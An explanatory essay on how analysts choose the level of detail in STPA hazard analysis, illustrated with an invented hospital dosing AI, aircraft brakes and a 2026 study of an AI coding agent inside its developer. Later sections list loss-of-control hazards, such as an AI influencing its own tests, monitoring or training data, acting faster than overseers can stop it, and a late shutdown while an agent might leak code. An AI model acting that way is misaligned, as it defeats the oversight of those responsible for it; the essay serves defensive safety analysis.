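# Choosing the level of abstraction in hazard analysis of AI systems

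## How STPA looks for hazards

In hazard analysis, safety engineers look for ways a system could cause harm before it does. They use it on aircraft, power plants and medical devices, and some researchers now use it on AI systems. Every hazard analysis works from a description of the system, and the analysts have to decide how detailed to make it. For a system that includes an AI, a few boxes for people, software and the AI might be enough, or the analysts might go down to the processors and the layers of a neural network.

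System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) leaves the choice of abstraction level unusually open. It treats safety as a matter of control and feedback. In this view, accidents happen when the people and programs in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. Leveson and Thomas (2018) set out the method's terms and four steps in the *STPA Handbook*. STPA has only recently been applied to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites work by Rismani and colleagues, Mylius, and Barrett and colleagues, all from 2024 or later.

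In an invented example, a hospital's AI assistant drafts doses of a blood thinner, a clinician approves or rejects each draft, and a pump delivers the approved dose into the patient's vein. Too much of the drug causes bleeding and too little lets clots form. The right dose depends on the patient's weight and on a blood test that measures clotting.

### From losses to a drawing of control

In the first step the analysts settle what they want to prevent. A *loss* is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Injury is the obvious one, but a leak of patient records or a damaged reputation can count too. For the dose assistant, one loss will do:

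- L-1: The patient dies or suffers an injury.

A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions in its environment. Here the analysts might write:

- H-1: The patient receives the blood thinner at a rate outside the limits for their weight and latest clotting test. [L-1]

H-1 is deliberately worded to omit the assistant, the clinician and the pump. "The assistant drafts a wrong dose" is a possible cause of the hazard, and analysts who listed it at this stage would be likely to overlook other causes of the same overdose, such as a pump that runs fast. Leveson and Thomas also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", since the hazards are supposed to define what unsafe means.

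Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the rate must stay within the limits. A second constraint applies if the first fails, and requires someone or something to detect and correct the failure. The same pattern works for AI systems in general. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* includes one such pair of constraints. Safeguards must match or exceed the actual capabilities of a deployed AI, and the system must detect any mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI.

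The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. A *controller* is a person, team or program that decides on *control actions*, the commands it sends down to the thing it controls. *Feedback* is the information that comes back up. Each controller has a *process model*, its beliefs about the thing it controls, and a way of choosing actions based on those beliefs. Leveson and Thomas use "beliefs" for software as well as people, and a program's beliefs are the stored values and built-in assumptions on which it acts.

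The diagram for the dose assistant needs four boxes. The clinician goes at the top because they have authority over the rest. The AI assistant and the pump sit side by side below, and the patient, who is the controlled process, is at the bottom. The clinician requests a dose from the assistant, which returns a draft based on the patient's record. The clinician sends the pump an approval, which sets the rate and keeps the pump running until the clinician withdraws it. The pump reports its current rate. Blood tests and vital signs go from the patient up to the clinician.

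Leveson and Thomas tie control to authority and purposeful decisions, so a draft that the clinician is free to reject counts as feedback, even though one could argue that it steers the clinician. They add that labelling mistakes of this sort usually do little damage. Analysts who mislabel a control action as feedback will come across it again in the fourth step, when they ask how feedback could go wrong.

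In such a drawing, an arrow means only that a channel exists. The message may not arrive, may be wrong, or may have no effect. A box is named for its role, so in the handbook's running aircraft example, "Autobrake Controller" is a good label and "Single Board Computer" is a bad one. The assistant's box therefore stands for the job of drafting doses, however that job is implemented.

### Unsafe control actions and loss scenarios

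In the third step the analysts take each control action and ask how it could lead to a hazard. An *unsafe control action* is one that leads to a hazard in a given context because it is missing, given, mistimed or of the wrong duration. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete. An excessive dose or an insufficient one falls under the second type, as a harmful way of giving the action. For the clinician's approval, the analysis might yield these:

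| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The clinician does not approve a dose when the patient has a clot and no blood thinner is running. | H-1 |
| Given | The clinician approves a drafted dose when it exceeds the limit for the patient's weight. | H-1 |
| Mistimed | The clinician approves a lower dose too late, after a clotting test has shown that the current rate is too high. | H-1 |
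| Wrong duration | The clinician leaves an approval in force too long, after a clotting test has shown that the infusion must stop. | H-1 |

The fourth type applies only because an approval lasts until the clinician withdraws it. With separate "start" and "stop" buttons, the same problem would be a stop command that comes too late.

Each entry names the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context matters most, since approving a dose is the clinician's job and becomes dangerous only in certain circumstances. It must describe the true state of affairs. An entry should not say "The clinician approves a dose while wrongly believing that it is within the limit", because the false belief is a cause, and the analysts look for causes in a later step. They also may not remove an entry because a safeguard exists. If the pump had a built-in maximum rate, the second row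 would stay in the table, because the maximum could be set wrongly or not suit this patient. STPA is a worst-case method, and the analysts do not have to estimate how likely any entry is.

The fourth step asks why. A *loss scenario* explains why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not be carried out. The second sort is the simpler: the clinician approves the right dose, the network drops the message, and the pump carries on at the old rate. For the first sort, the analysts start from an unsafe control action and work backwards through the controller's beliefs to the feedback behind them. Take the second row of the table:

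*The patient weighs 80 kilograms. The record contains the weight in pounds, as the bare number 176. The assistant treats this as kilograms and drafts a dose 2.2 times too high. The screen shows the clinician the dose but not the weight behind it. The clinician believes that the draft fits the patient, and approves it. The pump delivers exactly what the clinician approved.* [H-1]

The scenario already suggests a remedy, showing the weight next to the dose, but it is unfinished. Leveson and Thomas hold that a scenario involving bad feedback must also explain why the feedback was bad, since people cannot prevent what they cannot explain. In one of their examples, an aircraft's brake controller never receives the signal that the wheels have touched down. They first mark the missing explanation with a "Why?" and then list causes such as a wet runway, a filter that delays the signal and a failed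 sensor. Analysts normally also add sensors and actuators to the drawing at this step. This is a first case of refinement, which means replacing one box or arrow with several more detailed ones. For the dose assistant, the missing explanation lies inside the box labelled "AI assistant".

### Failure modes analysis and fault trees

Two older methods set the level of detail differently. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from parts. The analyst lists the components and the ways each can fail, then traces every failure forward to its effect on the whole system. The *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) works through an example with two amplifiers wired in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Ninety per cent of failures leave an amplifier "open", which is harmless as long as the other one works. Five per cent are short circuits, which disable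 the system, and the remaining five per cent are a mixture of 28 other modes that the analyst cautiously counts as equally bad. Adding up the harmful entries gives a 2 in 10,000 chance that a single failure disables the system. Assuming that every failure was fatal would have made the figure ten times higher.

The list of parts determines how detailed such a table is. The US military standard for the method, *Procedures for Performing A Failure Mode Effects and Criticality Analysis*, defines the level of detail as the "level of indenture" at which the analyst postulates failures, meaning how far down the hierarchy of assemblies and parts the list goes. For the dose system, the rows might be the pump's motor, its battery, the network link and the screen. A row for the AI assistant is harder to fill in. "Drafts a wrong dose" is only loosely a failure mode, because the assistant may be working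 as usual on a record that lacks a unit.

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from one undesired event at the top back to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR gates. For the dose system, the top event could be "patient receives more than twice the permitted rate". Under it, an OR gate would join "pump runs faster than approved" and "approved dose is too high". The second would require both a bad draft and a clinician who does not catch it, joined by an AND gate. Like STPA, fault tree analysis begins with an outcome that people want to avoid, but it differs in what its branches contain and where they end. Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to set a "limit of resolution", which for a telephone could be the handset, its screws or, absurdly, its atoms. The analyst then assumes no knowledge of what happens below that limit.

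The analyst can therefore choose how far down to go, but there is a natural limit. When the aim is to calculate a probability, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at component failures for which data are obtainable. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives similar advice, but adds that the analyst has reason to go further when someone has to make a decision about subcomponents, or when the analyst cannot show that two events are independent, for instance because they share a power supply.

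Events that an analyst leaves out can also contribute more to the risk of failure than the events counted. Vesely and colleagues imagine a system in which the events under study each have a probability of about one in 1,000. Duplicating the equipment lowers that to one in a million. But if events outside the chosen boundary have a probability of one in 10,000, they become the main source of failure, and the system is a hundred times less reliable than calculated.

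The case for STPA over both methods rests on accidents in which no component failed. The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed during its descent. When its legs unfolded, sensors in them picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, stresses that every component performed as specified, so a search for component failures could easily miss the problem. In STPA's terms, the computer gave the shutdown command while the craft was in the air because misleading feedback had made its process model show the craft on the ground. According to Leveson and Thomas, the software was running that early only because its engineers wanted to even out the load on the processor.

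A fault tree might still have caught the flaw. NASA allows software errors, human errors and any other pertinent event into the tree, so an analyst who thought of a false touchdown signal could have included one. But the tree holds only the faults that the analyst has thought of and judges realistic. Leveson and Thomas claim that in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method and cite presentations at MIT's own workshops as evidence, so the claim needs independent support before anyone relies on it.

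STPA has a wider scope, but it lacks the lower limit on detail that failure data provide. It does not require probabilities, so analysts can keep dividing the system into smaller parts even when they have no data on them. It also does not start from a parts list. Leveson and Thomas say an analysis can start with just one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and none of the four steps fixes how much of the system a single box may represent.

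What a box in the drawing stands for may matter little for a brake controller, but for the dose assistant it determines what the analysts can find. Several faults could explain why the assistant seemed to treat 176 pounds as 176 kilograms. The program that fetches the record may have dropped the unit, or the assistant's learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data, may have been trained on few patient weights in pounds. The record may also have been in kilograms all along, with a processor fault corrupting the number. The four-box drawing puts all of these possibilities in one box. "AI assistant" could stand for a service that the hospital rents, the program that gathers the record and passes on the request, a set of trained model weights, or the processors that do the arithmetic. STPA can be applied to any of these readings, so the analysts have to decide which one to draw.

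## What a level of abstraction is

The "AI assistant" box could mean, for example, a rented service or a rack of processors. These differ in kind as well as in detail, and the hospital may have no control over either. Analysts therefore have to separate the level of abstraction from the other choices that shape the drawing before they can choose a level.

A control structure's *level of abstraction* is how much detail about functions and their implementation it keeps. In practice, analysts use the term to compare two drawings of the same system, and a drawing made by refining another is at the lower level. Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss (2017), in *Modelling multiple levels of abstraction in hierarchical control structures*, point out that analysts can draw a system with a handful of controllers, however complex it is, or with many more. Changing the boxes also changes the arrows. If the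 assistant is split into a program that gathers the record and a learned component that drafts the dose, the drawing needs an arrow between the two, and the clinician's request must go to one of them.

A level of abstraction is relative, so it makes little sense to call a drawing with four boxes "abstract" without comparing it to something else. The level can also vary within a drawing. For example, analysts can split the assistant into six boxes and leave the pump as one.

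### Four separate choices

One possible fault in the dose system was a processor that corrupts the patient's weight. The four-box drawing has no processor in it. There are four possible reasons for that, each with its own remedy:

| Choice | Why the drawing has no processor | How analysts would bring it in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional or physical description | The boxes stand for jobs, and a processor is a piece of equipment. | Add a physical diagram, or draw the job that the processor does. |
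| Coarse or fine parts | The processor's work is inside the "AI assistant" box. | Refine the box. |
| System boundary | The processor belongs to a vendor, whom the analysts count as part of the environment. | Move the boundary. |
| Life-cycle phase | The processor ran only during training, and the drawing covers daily use. | Draw the development phase as well. |

Only the second row is purely a matter of refinement, and the first is the easiest to confuse with it. Leveson and Thomas treat the control structure as a functional model, so its arrows need not match any wires. An older scheme, the abstraction hierarchy of the engineer Jens Rasmussen, is organised mainly by the step from function to equipment. *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* (2006) describes it as five levels that run from functional purpose to physical form. People work down the levels to find the cause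 of a malfunction and up them to find out what a part is for. *Rasmussen's legacy* (2017) applies the same hierarchy to engineering specifications. "Lower" therefore means "closer to the equipment" to some engineers and "in smaller pieces" to others. These meanings can differ, since "the vendor's data centre" is physical but very coarse, while "converts pounds to kilograms" is functional but fine. In practice, descriptions in smaller pieces tend to be closer to the equipment, because it is easier to match a small function to a particular program or chip.

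A system's boundary is distinct from its level of abstraction. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to include within the boundary the parts that the system's designers have some control over. For example, the designers of a nuclear power plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but they can't control the wind and perhaps can't choose where the nearest city is. Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA glossary*, which adapts the method to software, adds that a boundary may mark only a division of responsibility. For a software component, the processor that runs it may count as part of the environment.

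If the processor is inside a box, it remains part of the system, and the analysts can open the box when they look for loss scenarios. If it is outside the system boundary, they treat its faults as conditions that the system must withstand, and somebody else has to prevent them. A reader of the four-box drawing cannot tell which the analysts meant unless they write it down.

Rejzek and colleagues represent the phases with two drawings from an earlier book by Leveson, one of a system's development and the other of its operation. Some boxes, such as company management, appear in both. Rejzek and colleagues warn against analysing the phases separately, because the drawings are meant to show how the phases affect each other. For example, design documents and hazard analyses pass from development to operation, and problem reports go back. Training an AI is part of development, so a drawing of the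 AI in daily use will leave training out, however detailed the drawing becomes.

### Authority is not abstraction

Engineers also use "high-level" in two senses. Leveson and Thomas write of high-level controllers at the top of a control structure diagram, and elsewhere of applying STPA at a higher, more abstract level. The diagram's vertical axis shows authority. Air traffic control goes above the flight crew because it issues instructions and clearances and has wider goals, such as keeping many aircraft apart. The crew goes above the brake controller for similar reasons.

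None of this determines how detailed the boxes are. Leveson and Thomas draw two or three pilots as a single "flight crew". Splitting that box into individual pilots would lower the level of abstraction without changing the pilots' authority over the aircraft. Yang's control structure for an automated highway-driving feature is layered by driving task, so strategic decisions such as choosing a route rank above tactical ones such as changing lanes. The route planner makes broader decisions than the program that changes lanes, but it is no more abstract.

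A drawing can have many layers and still lack detail where it matters. One that runs from a government regulator through a company's managers down to "AI system" has almost no detail about the AI. The number of layers is easy to confuse with the level of detail because refining a drawing often adds layers. When analysts break a box into its parts, they may find another controller, which becomes a new layer between the existing ones.

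### Refining an aircraft's wheel brakes

The standard example of refinement, from Leveson and Thomas, starts with the hazard that an aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Preventing this requires controlling how the aircraft slows down, speeds up and steers. One more specific hazard is therefore that the aircraft does not slow down enough after landing, after a rejected take-off or while taxiing. If the diagram shows only a flight crew and an aircraft, analysts can ask what happens if the crew does not slow the aircraft, but little more.

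Leveson and Thomas begin by dividing the means of slowing down into subsystems, including wheel braking and reverse thrust, which redirects the engines' thrust forwards. Analysts can then ask what happens if the crew relies on a subsystem that does not operate. This happened when a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. Treating reverse thrust as a separate subsystem lets analysts record the case in which the crew applies high power when the reversers have not deployed.

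Next, the analysts add detail to the wheel braking subsystem by including an automatic controller, the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU). The brakes now have two controllers, the crew and the BSCU, so the analysts have to decide what each is responsible for. The BSCU applies the brakes when the crew asks, pulses them in a skid, and brakes automatically after a landing or a rejected take-off. The crew decides when and how to brake, configures the BSCU, monitors it, and takes over if it malfunctions. With the BSCU in the model, analysts can ask whether it might brake when nobody wants it to, for example during a normal take-off, and check the responsibilities for gaps and conflicts.

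The responsibilities then determine the control actions. The crew needs ways to brake manually, to arm and set the unit, and to disarm it. The diagram gains no new boxes, but one broad arrow becomes several specific commands, and analysts can apply the four types of unsafe control action to each. They can trace "the crew does not arm the unit before landing" to a hazard, whereas "the crew commands the unit" is too vague to analyze usefully.

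Feedback comes from the responsibilities too. For each one, Leveson and Thomas ask what the controller has to believe in order to carry it out, and then what information could support that belief:

| The unit's responsibility | What it must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Brake when the crew asks | The crew has requested braking | Brake pedal position |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds and the inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's motion |
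| Brake by itself after landing or a rejected take-off | The aircraft has landed, or the crew has rejected the take-off | Weight on the wheels and the angle of the throttle lever |

Analysts can now ask whether each controller gets the information it needs. Wheel speed alone might not be enough to detect a skid, for instance, because a locked wheel on a sliding aircraft gives the same reading as a wheel on a parked one. Similarly, the crew can take over from a faulty unit only if they know it is faulty, so analysts add an arrow to the drawing to show faults being reported to the crew.

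Finally, Leveson and Thomas show two controllers inside the unit, one for automatic braking (the autobrake) and one for the hydraulics. Their unsafe control actions for the brakes are at this level. One is that the autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. Analysts can also ask about the relationship between the two controllers, which the model did not show when the unit was a single box. For example, they can ask what the hydraulic controller should do when the autobrake and the pilots' pedals call for different amounts of braking, or whether the crew also loses the hydraulic controller if they switch off the unit because the autobrake is misbehaving.

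By the end the wheel brakes are several levels more detailed than when they started. Reverse thrust is still one box.

### What the arrows can leave out

A box's label names a role, and an arrow's label should likewise name the information sent rather than the medium. For example, Leveson and Thomas prefer "BSCU power on/off" to "BSCU button", "Shared bus" or "Encoded digital packets".

They are equally opposed to uninformative labels such as "Command", "Status" and "Computer". Abstract labels are easy to confuse with vague ones. "Open/close valves" is abstract because it leaves out the wiring but keeps what analysts need for the next step. "Draft dose" is abstract in the same useful way in the dose system, whereas "AI output" would be vague because analysts could not work out from it what a harmful output would be.

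One arrow can also stand for a whole chain of equipment. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot presses a button on a console, an embedded computer encodes the command in a digital packet, and the packet passes through a network switch, a radio transmitter and a satellite before a receiver on the aircraft picks it up. The first drawing needs only one arrow from the pilot to the aircraft, because all that matters at that stage is that the pilot can send flight commands somehow. The clinician's request to the AI assistant is a similar arrow, even if it crosses the hospital's network and the internet to reach a vendor's server.

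Analysts can leave sensors and actuators out of the drawing until they develop the loss scenarios. In a new project they may have to, because nobody has chosen the equipment yet. Leveson and Thomas regard this as the best time to start, because analysts can then use the analysis to set requirements for the communication path instead of criticising the path afterwards. They also recommend starting with an abstract drawing when the design is finished, because it gives quicker results and reveals the broader problems first. But they do not recommend omitting things unnecessarily, and analysts who already know about a controller or an important feedback path have no reason to leave it out.

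### Keeping several levels consistent

Analysts who refine a drawing step by step produce several versions and, according to Rejzek and colleagues, typically discard the early ones. They then lose the overview and the record of how the details came about. Rejzek and colleagues propose distinguishing the model from its views. The model is everything the analysts have recorded about the controllers, control actions and feedback. A diagram is one view of it, much as several maps can show the same public transport network. The coarse and detailed drawings of the wheel brakes would both remain in use as views of a single model.

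This works only if the diagrams do not contradict each other. Rejzek and colleagues derived 12 rules for using several diagrams of one system and 22 rules and consistency checks for diagrams at different levels of abstraction. Under the first set, a controller may appear on more than one diagram, and a diagram may show only some of that controller's control actions. But every element must appear on at least one diagram. Analysts must also check every control action on every diagram for unsafe control actions, because they could otherwise miss a command drawn only on a detailed diagram.

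Under the rules for levels, an item of feedback may have several receivers only if they are related as parent and child, with one box inside another. Wheel speed could go to the BSCU on a coarse diagram and to the hydraulic controller on a finer one, because the BSCU contains the hydraulic controller and both arrows show the same signal. The flight crew is not inside the BSCU, so if the crew also needs wheel speed, that is a second item of feedback, which can go wrong in its own ways.

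Rejzek and colleagues developed these rules from their own and published examples and checked them after the fact. They intended to try them from the start of a project on parts of the European Spallation Source, a research facility in Sweden built around a proton accelerator. They name two drawbacks. Analysts may concentrate on individual pieces and forget the whole, and someone has to keep the diagrams consistent, for which they recommend software. *The Challenges of Supporting STPA with a Software Tool* (Björnsdóttir, Brown and Rejzek, 2018) lists maintaining this consistency among the difficulties of writing such software. When an analyst splits a controller in two, the program has to track which unsafe control actions and scenarios depended on the original controller and need review.

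A stricter approach is to prove that the levels agree. *Systematic hierarchical analysis of requirements for critical systems* (Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues, 2024) combines an STPA-style analysis with Event-B, a mathematical language for describing systems at successive levels of detail. One of its examples is a secure room that only authorised people may enter. The analysis begins with two agents, two components and three actions, just enough to express the room's purpose. The detailed drawing has three agents, seven components and 16 actions.

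They then introduce a "secure door", which by definition opens only for authorised users, without yet specifying how. At the next level, they replace it with an ordinary door and a secure lock. They also add an alarm, because their analysis of the secure door showed that a user might leave it open. Further down, they replace the secure lock with an ordinary lock and a card that the system checks against a fingerprint. At each level, they prove that the more detailed design still meets the requirement above it. Some failures remain possible, but they become concrete enough to work on. For example, an unauthorised person in the room becomes, several levels down, an unauthorised person with a valid card.

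Such a proof must start from a precise requirement, and it covers only what the analysts put into the mathematical description. "Only authorised users enter" is precise enough, but to prove that "the assistant drafts a sensible dose", someone would first have to define "sensible".

### Levels relative to the software under analysis

Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, defines levels for teams that analyse one piece of software rather than a whole aircraft. The glossary of its Trustable Software Framework defines these levels relative to the software under analysis and a given set of losses and hazards. At the *entry level*, analysts look at the role of the software as a whole, or of its main functions, in a larger system. At a higher level, the software appears only as part of some controller or controlled process. At a lower level, analysts look at a component or a particular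 aspect of the software.

For a hospital team analysing its AI assistant, the four-box drawing is at the entry level because the assistant has its own box. A higher-level drawing might have one box for "hospital dosing service" and one for the patient. A lower-level drawing would show the learned component and the program that gathers the record. For the company that supplied the learned component, the same four-box drawing is above the entry level because its product is inside the "AI assistant" box. Two teams could therefore both report that they worked at the entry level but have drawn different things.

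Software alone does not usually harm anyone, so a loss such as injury may make sense only at a higher level that includes the patient. Eclipse also offers a practical test for when to change levels. If analysts find it hard to state a constraint in specific terms, they probably need a lower or a higher level. For example, "the assistant handles units correctly" does not specify who must do what. The four-box drawing does not make this clear either, because none of its arrows is labelled with a weight or a unit. Once the program that gathers the record has its own box, the constraint can become "the record program passes on every weight together with its unit", which someone can test. At the lower level, a code review or a test that deliberately introduces faults may be more suitable than STPA.

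### Is a safety filter part of the AI?

Many developers put a safety filter around a language model. The filter is a separate program, often a learned component itself, that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks what it classes as harmful. Analysts have to decide whether to include the filter in the "AI" box or treat it as a separate controller.

Suppose the dose assistant has a filter that withholds any draft that exceeds the maximum dose for the patient's weight. Eclipse requires a controller to have a goal, a way to affect the controlled process, a model of that process, a rule for deciding when to act, and some feedback. The filter has all of these, so it is a controller. Its goal is to keep excessive doses from reaching the clinician, its control action is to withhold a draft, and it acts on a stored weight, a maximum dose and the current draft.

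The filter controls whether drafts are delivered. Withholding a draft does not change how the learned component produces the next one, so analysts who draw the filter as controlling that component would be overstating its role. Drawing it that way would be fair if the filter could stop the component partway through a draft or trigger a new one.

Two similar safeguards do not pass the test. The first is a learned component that developers train to refuse certain requests. The refusal is a behaviour of the component, because there is no separate decision-maker and no commands or feedback pass between the refusal and the rest of the component. The second is a monitor that only marks suspicious drafts for the clinician. Its marks are feedback for the same reason as the assistant's drafts, even if the clinician always acts on them.

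The filter is a controller, but it does not need its own box in every diagram. The BSCU contained two controllers, and Leveson and Thomas drew it as one box until they needed to distinguish the two. Similarly, the filter can be part of the "AI assistant" box on a coarse diagram and a separate controller on a finer one, and the parent-child rule keeps the two diagrams consistent. The choice of boundary is separate from the choice of level, because a hospital that rents the assistant might treat the filter as the vendor's responsibility at either level.

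Analysts have good reasons to draw the dose assistant's filter separately. If the filter shares a box with the learned component, they have nowhere to write that the filter withholds a draft when the patient has a clot and needs the drug at once. They are also unlikely to ask where the filter gets its information. If it reads the same record as the assistant, which gives the weight as 176 with no unit, it will calculate the maximum for a patient of 176 kilograms and let the excessive dose through. The single box is also hard to defend if someone at the vendor can loosen the filter's limit or switch the filter off without touching the learned component, because the drawing should show that control action going to the filter.

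## Why a coarse model can find real hazards

Drawing the safety filter separately helps the hospital's analysts, but the four-box diagram was enough to show that the clinician approves doses without seeing the patient weight used to calculate them. The clinician would lack this information whatever software runs behind the "AI assistant" box.

The general case for starting with a coarse drawing rests on four premises:

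- Stakeholders define losses for the whole system, so analysts can look for hazards before they know how the parts work.
- Many hazards come from missing feedback, delay or conflicting authority, which show up in a drawing that leaves out the implementation.
- A requirement that analysts find at this level binds every implementation.
- Analysts can examine a small drawing thoroughly.

All four hold often enough to be useful, but each has exceptions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a 2026 workshop paper by Carlucci, Fillingham, Walpole and Kryś, is a good test case. They analyse an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it, using a generic company they reconstructed from public documents. They assume the company already has safeguards such as automated monitoring, human code review and restricted execution environments, and ask what could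 still go wrong. They are concerned that people might become unable to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

The paper deliberately uses a high level of abstraction to keep the analysis tractable and easy to interpret. A full model would have to split monitoring, code review, automated testing and release, access control, incident response and deployment decisions into many interacting parts. The paper rejects such a model as too dense for exploratory work. This explains why the model is small, but its findings can be trusted only if the four premises hold.

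### Losses belong to the whole system

Google's engineers give an example in slides for a talk (USENIX, 2025). One of Google's systems publishes road closures on its maps, and the incident to avoid is a closed road that the map does not mark as closed. The effect on a driver is the same whichever program dropped the closure, so analysts can state the problem without naming a program.

Carlucci and colleagues do the same for the AI company. Their six losses are the loss of intellectual property, of integrity regarding ethical standards or safety policies, of reputation, of revenue or shareholder value, of legal standing, and of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They concentrate on intellectual property and human control. Eight hazards lead to these losses:

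| Hazard | State of the system |
|---|---|
| H-1 | The AI has more technical permissions than its task requires. |
| H-2 | The company integrates the AI's output without effective independent verification. |
| H-3 | Critical monitoring data passes only through automated filters before it reaches a person. |
| H-4 | The safeguards do not match the AI's actual capabilities or autonomy. |
| H-5 | The AI works on a problem outside the range for which the company validated it. |
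| H-6 | The AI acts faster than the people and programs overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene. |
| H-7 | The AI influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to evaluate it. |
| H-8 | The deployment has dependencies that prevent a safe rollback or shutdown. |

Analysts can write this list without knowing how the AI works inside. But some entries are closer to causes than to hazards. H-3 includes automated filters as the cause of the problem, so analysts who start from it could overlook cases where a person filters badly.

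The premise also has a weakness that more detail would not fix, because what counts as "the whole system" depends on whose system it is. Carlucci and colleagues define losses from the developer's point of view, so their list does not include loss of life. They treat society as a separate, higher-level stakeholder affected by the company's outputs, and argue that mixing the two levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce usable requirements. That boundary is defensible, but if the dose assistant's vendor defined its losses the same way, a patient's death might appear only as damage to the vendor's reputation and revenue.

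### Missing feedback, delay and conflicting authority

The best-documented example from working software is Google's quota rightsizer. Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss describe it in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a 2024 USENIX article about site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping large online services running. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and the rightsizer lowers a service's quota when the service consistently uses less than that. The obvious unsafe control action is to lower the quota below what the service needs.

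When they asked why that might happen, one scenario stood out. The rightsizer gets its estimate of a service's usage from a complicated calculation that combines figures from several data collectors. If that estimate were too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still cut the service's quota below what it needed. Engineers had given a lot of attention to the rule for adjusting quotas and much less to the information it relied on.

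In 2021 the rightsizer received wrong figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. As a precaution, the system held the change for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it did not notify anyone. It then applied the lower quota, which caused a significant outage.

With only three boxes, for the engineers, the rightsizer and the quota system, an analyst can already ask what happens if the usage figure is wrong and how the engineers would find out. Still, it is easy to draw the right boxes after an outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* gives an example that depends less on hindsight, a four-box control structure from a real analysis at Google. As soon as the analysts had drawn it with the system's experts, they noticed that one controller lacked the feedback it needed for its decisions. Further analysis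 found other design problems. The boxes are labelled only with letters, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the missing feedback was.

Delay matters most in the coding-agent study. Carlucci and colleagues draw three controllers, with the company's codebase as the process at the bottom:

| Controller | Control actions |
|---|---|
| Safety and security oversight | Stop an instance of the AI; replace its output with that of a trusted AI |
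| Software engineer | Stop an instance; give commands by chat; change permissions |
| AI coding agent | Write code; run commands |

They single out one unsafe control action, in which the oversight team stops the AI too late, after it has produced harmful output. They highlight two explanations. The team may recognise the problem but have to wait for the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team. Nothing has broken in either case, and the diagram only needs to show a stop command going down and monitoring data coming up.

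The drawing does not contain the numbers needed to tell whether the delay is dangerous. The public documents suggest that people review flagged activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, and that some tasks run for hours or a day. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews a session after it has finished. If the stop command relied on that review alone, it would come too late to stop that session. But the documents also describe automatic blocks on some of the agent's actions, so this review is not the only safeguard. Analysts can see from the coarse drawing which two times to compare, but someone at the company has to measure them.

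Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, had already identified late shutdown as a hazard in a similar setting. He analysed an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might send sensitive code outside it. In one of his scenarios, the security team is slow to shut the agent down because it lacks the authority to overrule research managers, who want the work finished. A diagram of people and teams can show this conflict of authority, but a model of the agent alone would not, however detailed. The two analyses are not fully independent, because Mylius commented on the later one and it cites his.

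Other hazards lie in the implementation. Holthaus gives the example of Ariane 5, a rocket that veered off course and destroyed itself on its first launch. One program passed a floating-point number to another, which treated it as a 16-bit integer. The receiving program had worked well on Ariane 4. A coarse drawing would have an arrow between the programs, and good analysts would ask what happens if the value is wrong. But they would not learn from the arrow that a faster rocket could produce a number too large for the format. Similarly, the rightsizer's engineers had to examine the data collectors and the calculation to find out how the usage figure could be wrong.

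Holthaus says that STPA narrows the search from millions of lines of code to a few hundred. On this account, engineers use the coarse model to decide where to look, but they still have to read the code.

### Gaps in published safety frameworks

Analysts can work at an even higher level of abstraction, without any design of the system. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), set out in Fleming's 2015 MIT thesis, starts from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who should control what, with what authority and using what information. The analysts ask whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate.

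AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic company, using published safety frameworks, reports on particular AI systems, and laws in force. Where these sources did not specify something a control loop needs, they recorded it as absent rather than guessing. In a second pass, they compared the resulting requirements with outside research, whistleblowers' accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown.

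The first pass produced about 50 gaps and questions in a table of 21 control relationships. The table's 15 controllers are five AIs, four technical systems such as access control, and six people or teams. The sources cover monitoring and enforcement fairly well, and the questions there are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the volume of new code.

The sources have much less on who sets policy. Four control actions have no named owner:

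- maintaining the policy on what the AI may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting the AI when confidence in it drops
- reporting incidents to the regulator

California law already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders might expect to see who is responsible for them. The sources also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules, such as the one that limits which commands the AI may run, but don't identify who writes the rules. Reviewers check each code change, but the sources don't identify anyone who would notice the rules loosening over several months.

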